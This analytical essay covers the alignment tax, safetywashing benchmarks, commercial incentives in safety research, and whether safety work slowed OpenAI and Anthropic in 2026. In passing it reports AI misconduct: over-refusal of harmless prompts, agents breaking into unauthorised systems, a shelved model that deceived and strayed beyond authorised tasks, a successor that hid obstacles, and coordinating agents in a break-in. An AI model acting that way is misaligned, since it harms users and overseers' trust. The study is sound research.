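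An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that 500 experts think the risk is overstated, and ten of them have a large financial stake in AI. Five of those ten publish their view, as do five of the other 490. Half of the published critics then have a large financial stake. A reader who noticed this might conclude that people hold the view because of money, although 98 per cent of the experts who hold it have no such stake.

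The same gap would affect the quality of the arguments that reach the public. Advocates can work on their arguments full time, while an unpaid sceptic writes in the evenings and may not bother to answer replies. A reader who compared the two bodies of writing would overrate the advocates' case. But the gap does not show that the advocates are wrong. The scientists who correctly warned that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer were also more motivated than the people who were unconcerned.

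One objection to this explanation is that motivation alone does not produce careful work. Many early writers on AI risk had little money or status to gain from the subject, and a critic who now writes insults might do no better on a salary. The gap has also narrowed as AI has become a political issue, since proposed rules give companies and investors a reason to pay for opposition. Paying people to examine the question regardless of their views is one way to address the difference in motivation. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament did this with expert forecasters, whose median estimate of extinction risk was far below that of the AI experts. But those forecasters had less technical knowledge, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of motive from that of expertise.

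### How to test the incentive objection

To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to follow people over time. She could recruit doctoral students in machine learning before they look for work and ask them anonymously every year how large they think the risk is. She would also record their employer, type of work, pay and shares, and the average opinion in their team. Some would join AI companies, others would stay in universities or go into safety research, and a few would later move again.

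| Explanation | Before joining an AI company | After joining | After leaving or selling the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial incentive | Similar to other students | Less worried, most of all among those with large shareholdings | Partly returns to the earlier view |
| Selection into jobs | Already less worried | Little change | Little change |
| Expertise | Similar to others with the same training | Changes with the work, whatever the pay | The change lasts |
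| Group loyalty | Similar to other students | Moves towards the team's opinion, in either direction | Moves towards the new team's opinion |
| Motivation gap | No particular pattern | Little change in private belief | More or less willing to speak, with the same belief |

The main calculation would compare changes in students' opinions rather than the opinions themselves. Suppose agreement that the risk is overstated rises from 3.0 to 3.6 among students who join companies, and from 3.0 to 3.3 among similar students who do not. The second rise presumably reflects news that reached everyone, so joining a company accounts for at most the remaining 0.3 points. Even that difference could have another cause, because students who are becoming less worried may apply to companies for that reason. Annual surveys would help by showing whether the change began before the application.

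Flotations and pay schemes offer a better test of whether money affects people's views. Employees who joined a company a few months apart may do the same work alongside the same colleagues, but own shares of very different value because the price rose in between. If the richer group worried less about AI risk, selection, expertise and loyalty could not easily explain the difference. If both groups held the same views, the incentive objection would be much weaker, at least for ordinary employees, though a founder with a billion-dollar stake might still respond differently.

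Such a study would need far more people than Field had. A researcher would need about 250 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between them in a single survey, if answers varied as much as they did in Field's. Following the same people over time would reduce that number to about 150, if their answers in different years had a correlation of 0.7. Large AI companies employ enough people, but they would have to let staff answer without fear that a manager might read their replies.

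The researcher should also ask for forecasts that can soon be checked, such as whether next year's models will pass a given safety test. Someone who becomes less worried after joining a company may have learned something true about the systems or may have started to ignore their faults. If new employees' forecasts become more accurate as they become less worried, that favours the first explanation. If they keep predicting fewer failures than occur, and those with the most shares underestimate failures the most, that would be much better evidence of a distorting motive than salary figures.

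## Whether alignment methods cost or add capability

Whatever a critic's motives, researchers can test the objection that training a model to behave well makes it worse at its job. Some people who fear AI worry instead that alignment makes models so much more useful that it brings dangerous systems closer. Researchers have found evidence of both losses and gains in capability, depending on the method and what they measured.

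### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability, money or time that developers lose by aligning a model. If *S* is the model's score on a test, we can write the tax as a share of the original score:

alignment tax = (*S*<sub>base</sub> − *S*<sub>aligned</sub>) ÷ *S*<sub>base</sub>

Suppose a base model scores 80 on a set of exam questions and the aligned version scores 76. Measured by exam score, the alignment tax is 4 ÷ 80, or 5 per cent. If office workers can use 50 of every 100 answers from the base model and 70 from the aligned one, the tax measured by usefulness is −40 per cent, which is a gain. Measured by time, the tax depends on whose time is counted. Alignment might add three days to a 100-day training run, making it 3 per cent longer, and still save every user a few minutes per task.

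Definitions of the alignment tax vary. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the difference between the two scores, which is harder to compare across tests with different scales. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats any improvement as a tax of zero, so its measure can record a loss but never a gain. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the difficulty of adding a method to a company's existing training, because developers are more likely to adopt methods that are easy to add.

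### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which it had trained to predict text from the internet, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
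2. The model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*.
3. The model answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

The reward model uses the scores of two answers, A and B, to estimate the probability that a rater prefers A, which it puts at 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a two-point lead for A gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the contractors' rankings. When the researchers tested reward models on contractors whose rankings were not used in training, the predictions were right about 70 per cent of the time. The contractors agreed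 with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so there was little room to do better.

An imperfect reward model can give high scores to bad answers, and a language model trained too hard to maximize the score will learn to produce them. The third step therefore penalizes the language model for moving far from the version produced in the first step. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, it also needs no reinforcement learning, though someone still has to supply a pair of answers for every prompt.

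### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. In tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT invented information in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

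InstructGPT's scores fell on several public benchmarks, including two tests of reading comprehension and one of translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing ordinary text prediction into the third step, which hardly affected the raters' preferences. The model then did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on reading comprehension and translation. The final training run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. The InstructGPT figure leaves out the contractors' work and the experimental runs.

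Benchmark results and raters' judgements differed partly because they covered different tasks. Public benchmarks tend to use tasks with answers that a program can check, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers used the models for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent, and the aligned model was clearly better for those customers.

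This is good evidence that the benefits of training a model to follow instructions can make up for any capability it loses. It is much weaker evidence about how much capability a model loses when it is trained to refuse or hold back, because InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when that was harmful. When told to be offensive, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. The effect on capability can also depend on a model's size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) found that a prompt telling models to be helpful, honest and harmless made small models do worse on one evaluation, but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters do noticeably better. On another test, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the prompt.

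### Refusal training and reasoning models

Models that reason at length before they answer give researchers a new way to measure the tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open model that had become much more willing to answer harmful questions as it learned to reason through hard problems. They trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals from one of two datasets. The SafeChain examples contain long reasoning about the request, while the DirectRefusal examples all contain the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal.

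| Safety training | Average score on three reasoning tests | Alignment tax | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | – | 60.4% |
| SafeChain | 56.3 | 11% | 30.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 49% | 0.8% |

After about ten minutes of DirectRefusal training on eight processors, the model reasoned worse than the ordinary model it was built from, which scored 40.8. The loss from SafeChain is less certain, because almost half of it comes from three questions in a mathematics competition. The competition is one of three tests and counts for a third of the average, but it has only 30 questions, and the model got nine right instead of 12.

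Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off between safety and reasoning ability seems unavoidable, but their results for two other models suggest a less regular pattern. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, SafeChain training lowered a DeepSeek model's score by one point and that of a model called LIMO by eight. LIMO's rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent, so it lost reasoning ability without becoming safer. That looks more like a result of clumsy training than a necessary effect of making a model safer.

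Later work supports that interpretation. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trace part of the tax to training a model on text it did not generate, which pulls it away from its own way of reasoning. In their method, the model generates its own answers, and a frozen copy given safety instructions provides feedback on each token. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than imitating another model's answers, and it helped small models most. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another method, which keeps the parameters most important for reasoning frozen during safety training.

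Sun and colleagues train on safety prompts and ordinary reasoning problems together. At each step they calculate one change to the parameters that would improve safety, *g*<sub>s</sub>, and another that would improve reasoning, *g*<sub>r</sub>. If the two conflict, they replace the safety change with

*g*<sub>s</sub> − [min(0, *g*<sub>s</sub> · *g*<sub>r</sub>) ÷ |*g*<sub>r</sub>|²] *g*<sub>r</sub>

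which removes the part that works against reasoning. Suppose safety calls for raising parameter A by 1 and lowering parameter B by 1, while reasoning calls for raising B by 1. The corrected safety change raises A by 1 and leaves B alone.

They tried this on three models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Average scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose by 3 per cent for the smallest model, fell by 1 per cent for the middle model and rose by just under 1 per cent for the largest. The middle model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93. A 2025 survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, had defined the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. These results are hard to reconcile with that definition.

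These results do not prove, however, that the safety training left capability unharmed. The models practised mathematics and coding during the same training, so part of any gain may have come from that practice. A fairer comparison would be with a model that had the practice but no safety training. The middle model's score on one coding test also fell by 15 per cent, from 39.8 to 33.7, a loss that the averages do not show.

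The largest loss was in answering harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which those scores don't measure. Sun and colleagues tested the middle model on such prompts. It refused about 5 per cent of them before safety training and 48 per cent afterwards. Extra training on harmless prompts brought this down to 22 per cent, with slightly weaker safety. The model then answered 78 per cent of these prompts, down from 95 per cent originally, a tax of 19 per cent. Ordinary users would notice less of a difference, because few of their questions look dangerous. But a toxicologist or a security engineer might find the model much less useful, even though it was still as good at mathematics.

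*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and performance together instead of assuming that making models safer reduces their performance. A small loss of capability may also mean that the safety is shallow. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that switching off the neurons most important for reasoning in two older models badly damaged their reasoning but barely affected their performance on a safety task. The paper concludes that the models refuse requests by habit, without reasoning about them. But the safety task was also much easier, so the damaged models may have still been able to do it for that reason.

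Nearly all of these reasoning experiments measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. They don't show how much capability an agent would lose if it were trained to stay within its limits on a long task, a behavior closer to what OpenAI needed in July 2026.

### The argument that alignment research speeds up dangerous AI

If alignment makes AI more useful, it may also help AI companies grow faster. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe and that much alignment work brings it closer. His argument does not depend on AI escaping human control.

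1. A deep understanding of nature makes both cures and weapons possible, and superintelligence would speed up the discovery of both.
2. Those discoveries may include a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most people.
3. An aligned AI might refuse to help with it, but other people can strip out the safeguards or build a system without them.
4. Alignment makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up its development.
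5. Alignment research therefore hastens the arrival of dangerous knowledge without protecting the world from it.

For the third step, Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who retrained an open model for a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. He calls alignment a kind of "market-supplied safety", which companies will provide because customers want it. He thinks the world has a much greater shortage of safety that nobody can sell, such as measures to stop dangerous technologies from spreading.

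RLHF fits the fourth step well because it turned a text predictor into a system that could follow customers' instructions, but the refusal training that halved a model's reasoning score does not fit that step. The third step is also weaker for the data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tried, because that filtering makes dangerous knowledge hard to add later. Nielsen accepts that alignment reduces some risks. His conclusion holds only if the harm from faster progress exceeds the benefit of keeping control of the systems, and he estimates neither.

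Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, defended his years of work on RLHF in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems without first building the basic solution and seeing where it failed. Several proposals for overseeing very capable systems, including debate, also build on RLHF. On capability, he thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually, and that too few people worked on safety for their side effects to be more than a small part of total progress.

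He also thought avoiding RLHF could backfire, because people would underestimate what the underlying models could do, and progress would come more suddenly once somebody found out. One commenter replied that it would be better still if people found out and then decided not to rush.

Another commenter estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. ChatGPT had reached about 100 million monthly users within two months. Christiano attributed more of its success to the free and convenient chat interface, and to progress since GPT-3 that the public had not noticed. Their disagreement narrowed when the commenter explained that he put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. An extra $10 billion would then be 2 to 5 per cent of a year's investment, which Christiano thought might bring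 advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He guessed that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The commenter believed that the extra $10 billion was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards human-level AI.

The participants looked for a comparison that would isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 by imitation and the next with RLHF, and Christiano judged the improvement real but modest. However, OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. The commenter cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users, as an example of what happens without RLHF, but that example relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

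Another objection was that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety, and if they would not have, he was responsible for the acceleration. He replied, correctly, that doing something sooner has effects even if it would have happened eventually, but this applies to the harm as well as the benefit. Bringing dangerous systems forward by four weeks would be worthwhile if RLHF also brought alignment research forward by a year, but not if it mainly improved chatbots. Nobody in the discussion had measured how far RLHF advanced alignment research, which matters at least as much as the $10 billion.

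### Whether safety benchmarks measure capability

Such disputes would be easier to settle if tests could distinguish a safer model from a more capable one. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that many tests cannot. The title refers to presenting general capability gains as safety progress. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which warns of extinction from AI, so they were criticising their own side.

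1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled every benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that none counted for more because of its units.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. Each model's value for this sum became its capability score, and this one number captured about 71 per cent of the variation.
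4. They ranked the models by capability score, and again by each safety benchmark, with the safest model at the top.
5. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other.

If four models rank A, B, C, D for capability and A, B, D, C for safety, the correlation between the two rankings is 80 per cent. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low.

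| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on oversight | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
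| Calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. For example, researchers have used GPQA to study how people could oversee superhuman systems, but Huang and colleagues used the same questions to measure reasoning. A company could therefore claim that a new model was safer because it did better on GPQA, ETHICS and TruthfulQA, even if the company had only made the model larger. In the same set of models, flattery and knowledge useful for weapons both increased with capability.

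ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI records whether it does wrong. A clever system can know that it should not deceive anyone and still do so. This is a strong reason to test behaviour as well as knowledge, although Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction without measuring how closely each benchmark's scores correlate with general capability.

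The study covered only 26 models, so a correlation of 30 per cent could easily be due to chance. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and with newer training methods, a benchmark that was independent of capability then may no longer be. It is also unclear whether larger size itself raises helpfulness scores, because the companies with the most computing power may also spend the most on alignment.

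Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory, which derives research problems from imagined risks, is a counterproductive guide to safety research. Their data support a narrower conclusion. The alignment benchmarks they examined give higher scores to answers people like, and people like competent answers. Those benchmarks cannot detect a model that behaves well only while someone is watching, so the study cannot show whether research on that problem is useful.

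### The safety research that companies have reason to do

A company has a motive to fund safety research that also improves its products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers by type of research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published them between January 2022 and July 2024. The study assessed whether each type would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its AI more useful.

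| Type of research | Papers | Commercial reasons for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes models more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company |
| Interpretability | 19 | May help in designing better models and in meeting rules on explanation |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up uses where mistakes are expensive |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps to satisfy regulators and lets companies influence the tests |
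| Power-seeking | 3 | Limits on it could make agents less valuable |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more reliable |
| New designs with built-in safety | 2 | Unlikely to improve products soon |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law, but adds little usefulness |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | May alarm the public and invite regulation or lawsuits |
| Safety among many interacting AI systems | 0 | Blame for failures is hard to assign |
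| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | – |

Research on human feedback, the most commercially useful type, accounted for 39 per cent of the papers. This supports Nielsen's claim that the market supplies some kinds of safety by itself, and gives some support to critics who say that much of what is called alignment research is product development. But commercial value doesn't fully explain the counts, since honesty would also help sales and was the subject of only three papers. Companies also keep some research secret, especially on robustness, where publishing might help attackers.

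Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three areas: deliberately misaligned test models, interacting systems and new designs with built-in safety. In a 2026 study with Apollo Research, OpenAI trained models to please a particular party as a check on the study's method, which is slight evidence against the forecast for test models. The neglect of interacting systems looks more serious after the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents coordinated with one another. Critics who say ordinary commercial engineering will supply enough safety have to explain who will pay for the work at the bottom of the table.

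### What would count as safety progress separate from capability

A more capable model can look safer merely because it has fewer occasions to misbehave. Suppose testers give an agent 100 tasks. It solves 60 honestly, and on ten of the other 40 it breaks into a system it has no permission to enter. Its successor solves 80 honestly and breaks in on eight of the other 20. The company could report that break-ins fell by a fifth, even though the new agent breaks in 40 per cent of the time when it is stuck, up from 25 per cent for the old one.

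If the developers instead retrained the first agent so that it still solved 60 tasks but broke in on only two of the other 40, the rate would fall from 25 to 5 per cent. That would be progress in safety, because capability had not changed. Developers could also measure progress in safety if retraining raised the agent's capability. If it solved 65 tasks after retraining, they could compare it with an agent that reached 65 through ordinary training. Any difference in break-ins would then be due to something other than capability.

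*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) suggests what such tests should record. It separates competence (whether the agent did the task), restraint (whether it stayed within its authority), and resistance (whether it rejected an attacker's control). Tests that record only whether a model refused or complied don't measure restraint, so they would miss an agent that completes a legitimate task by illegitimate means. The paper also argues that training cannot reliably teach restraint if the agent's instructions never state what it may do. Developers who want to measure or improve restraint therefore have to write those permissions down, including what the agent should do when a task turns out to be impossible.

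## Whether safety work slows, speeds or redirects frontier development

A safety method that doesn't lower a model's score on any test can still delay its release for months while engineers install it. Another method might lower a model's scores but speed up its developer's work, if customers trust the model enough to buy it and so fund the next one. The alignment tax on a single model is therefore a poor guide to how fast its developer moves, and a worse guide to how fast the industry moves, since a rival can move ahead whenever one developer waits.

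### Four hypotheses

Safety work might slow frontier development, because it takes time and computing power away from capability work. It might speed development up by making models more useful and by attracting staff, customers and investors. It might redirect development, so that companies build and release different products while capability rises as fast as before. Or it might be cosmetic, with companies publishing policies and test results but doing what they would have done anyway.

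| | Slows | Speeds | Redirects | Cosmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Later | Earlier | Some models cancelled or restricted, others on time | Set by commercial needs |
| Slope of capability inside the company | Lower | Steeper | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Time between finishing a model and releasing it | Similar, because internal models also come later | Shorter | Longer | Unchanged |
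| Product behaviour at a given capability | Fewer violations | More useful, easier to direct | Fewer violations, more restrictions | No better, except on published tests |

Safety work can speed up development in some ways and slow it in others. RLHF helped turn language models into products, while monitoring thousands of agents uses computing power that could have gone into research. The effect on one company can also differ from the effect on the whole frontier. If OpenAI waits three months while Anthropic holds the lead, the best score by any company's model does not change.

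### A delay and a lower slope

The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose the best score is 100 today, and compare a single three-month delay with a permanent 25% cut in the rate of progress, from 14 points a year to 10.5.

| | After six months | After one year | After two years |
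|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 107 | 114 | 128 |
| One three-month delay | 103.5 | 110.5 | 124.5 |
| Slope cut by a quarter | 105.25 | 110.5 | 121 |

The three-month delay reduces the score by 3.5 points at any later date, while the lower slope reduces it by 3.5 points after one year and 7 after two. The scores are identical after exactly one year, so someone who looked only then could not tell which had happened. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants more time for alignment research, because the delay adds three months once, whereas the lower slope makes every three years of progress take four.

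Measurement error makes the two harder to tell apart. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide, from five hours to 66, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. If every index score could be two points too high or too low, two scores could differ by four points through error alone. Four points is more than the lower slope reduces the score in its first year, though not in its second.

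The gap between a company's internal and public models can also mislead when it is measured in capability points. If a company always releases a model three months after finishing it, and capability rises by 14 points a year, its public models trail its internal ones by 3.5 points. If capability starts rising twice as fast, the gap grows to 7 points, and an outsider might conclude that the company had become more cautious when it had only become faster. Measuring the gap in months avoids this mistake.

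### What held models back in 2026

OpenAI has the longest public record of delays. In August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. At that level, the framework requires researchers to halt development until safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* calls this one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model in development over security. It also quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who thought OpenAI should have paused straight after the Hugging Face break-in.

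OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it kept its largest planned run on hold while staff studied smaller ones, and the stricter security caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for another 11 days. Even if OpenAI's capability had not improved at all during those 25 days, it would have lost only about one point, at a rate of 14 points a year. Holding back the largest run may have caused a greater loss, depending on how long the hold lasted and what the staff did in the meantime.

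OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If that was the replacement, customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer than planned, a delay equivalent to between 0.5 and 1.6 points on the index.

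When it announced GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked its work. The episode fits redirection best. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved, lost little time, and released a successor that was better in some respects and worse in others. This is hard to reconcile with the cosmetic hypothesis unless OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop GPT-6.1.

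OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that the company's stricter requirements slow its releases. OpenAI could gain from saying so, because it makes the company look responsible. But OpenAI also gave up training time that its competitors could use, and customers could see that GPT-6.1 never arrived.

A late or restricted model is not always evidence about safety work inside a company. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks but said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Google restricted access to a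 new Gemini model over safety concerns, according to a Guardian headline that Shapira links to. Restricted access fits redirection, because the developer can keep using the model.

Anthropic also had models that the public could not use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October and were still unreleased on 5 November. The gap may reflect caution, but a company also needs time to test a product, set its price and find enough chips to run it.

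### What safety work costs in computing power

Anthropic reported that safety work took up 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Moving all of that to capability research would have raised capability's share from 94 to 100 per cent, giving it about 6.4 per cent more computing power. A company whose computing power doubles every year grows by that much in about a month. If growth continued at that rate, a constant 6 per cent share for safety would keep the computing power for capability research about a month behind where it would otherwise be, without changing its growth rate.

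OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers. Automated classifiers inspect each token an agent produces and pass suspicious cases to other automated systems. Staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Even if the monitoring covered everything the company ran, annual doubling would offset the extra cost in about three months. The rate of growth would fall only if the cost kept rising, for example because each generation of models needed twice as much monitoring as the one before.

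These are rough upper estimates of one kind of cost. They leave out the researchers who work on safety instead of capability, and they assume safety research never helps capability. Monitors seem to interrupt work rarely. They blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents. That rate doesn't measure how much work stopped, since a single blocked action could end a long experiment.

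### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on a company's internal pace comes from METR, which worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people that held about 15 interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

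| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

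The last figure could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR also says that automating more research tasks could make progress faster still.

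METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of it. On that guess, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would explain 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic would have reached a pace of about 1.2 without AI's help. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

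METR had no obvious wish to find a substantial acceleration in AI R&D. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its team had not expected one. But readers cannot fully check the result. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

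METR gave outsiders a more accurate picture of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

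The assessment is strong evidence that safety work did not keep Anthropic from speeding up. It does not rule out that safety work slowed the company, which might have accelerated by a factor of 2.2 without it. Alignment may also have contributed to the speed-up that METR attributes to AI, because an AI research assistant saves time only if it follows instructions and reports its results honestly. METR's published figures cannot be used to separate that contribution from the effect of Claude's greater ability.

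### Labs that began with safety

Some writers think concern about safety started the AI race. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, told the podcast host Yascha Mounk that each leading laboratory began with the aim of being safer.

1. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, met at a lecture on safety before starting the company in 2010.
2. In 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman planned OpenAI as a more responsible alternative to DeepMind.
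3. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough.
4. Musk had spoken of his fear of extinction by AI since 2012, years before he founded xAI.

Each company founded to correct the last also became a competitor. Mallaby compares the founders to everyone else who is both excited and frightened by technology and goes ahead anyway. He still thinks more money for alignment would help.

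His history is better evidence about the founders' motives than about alignment research, since founding a company is not safety work. It also doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI. They might have built similar models there with less competitive pressure to move quickly. Or they might have sped up OpenAI's work while another rival took Anthropic's place.

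Dario Amodei accepts part of the criticism. His strategy for Anthropic is a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts careful practices and others copy them. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and after a few such messages those companies usually take an interest in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

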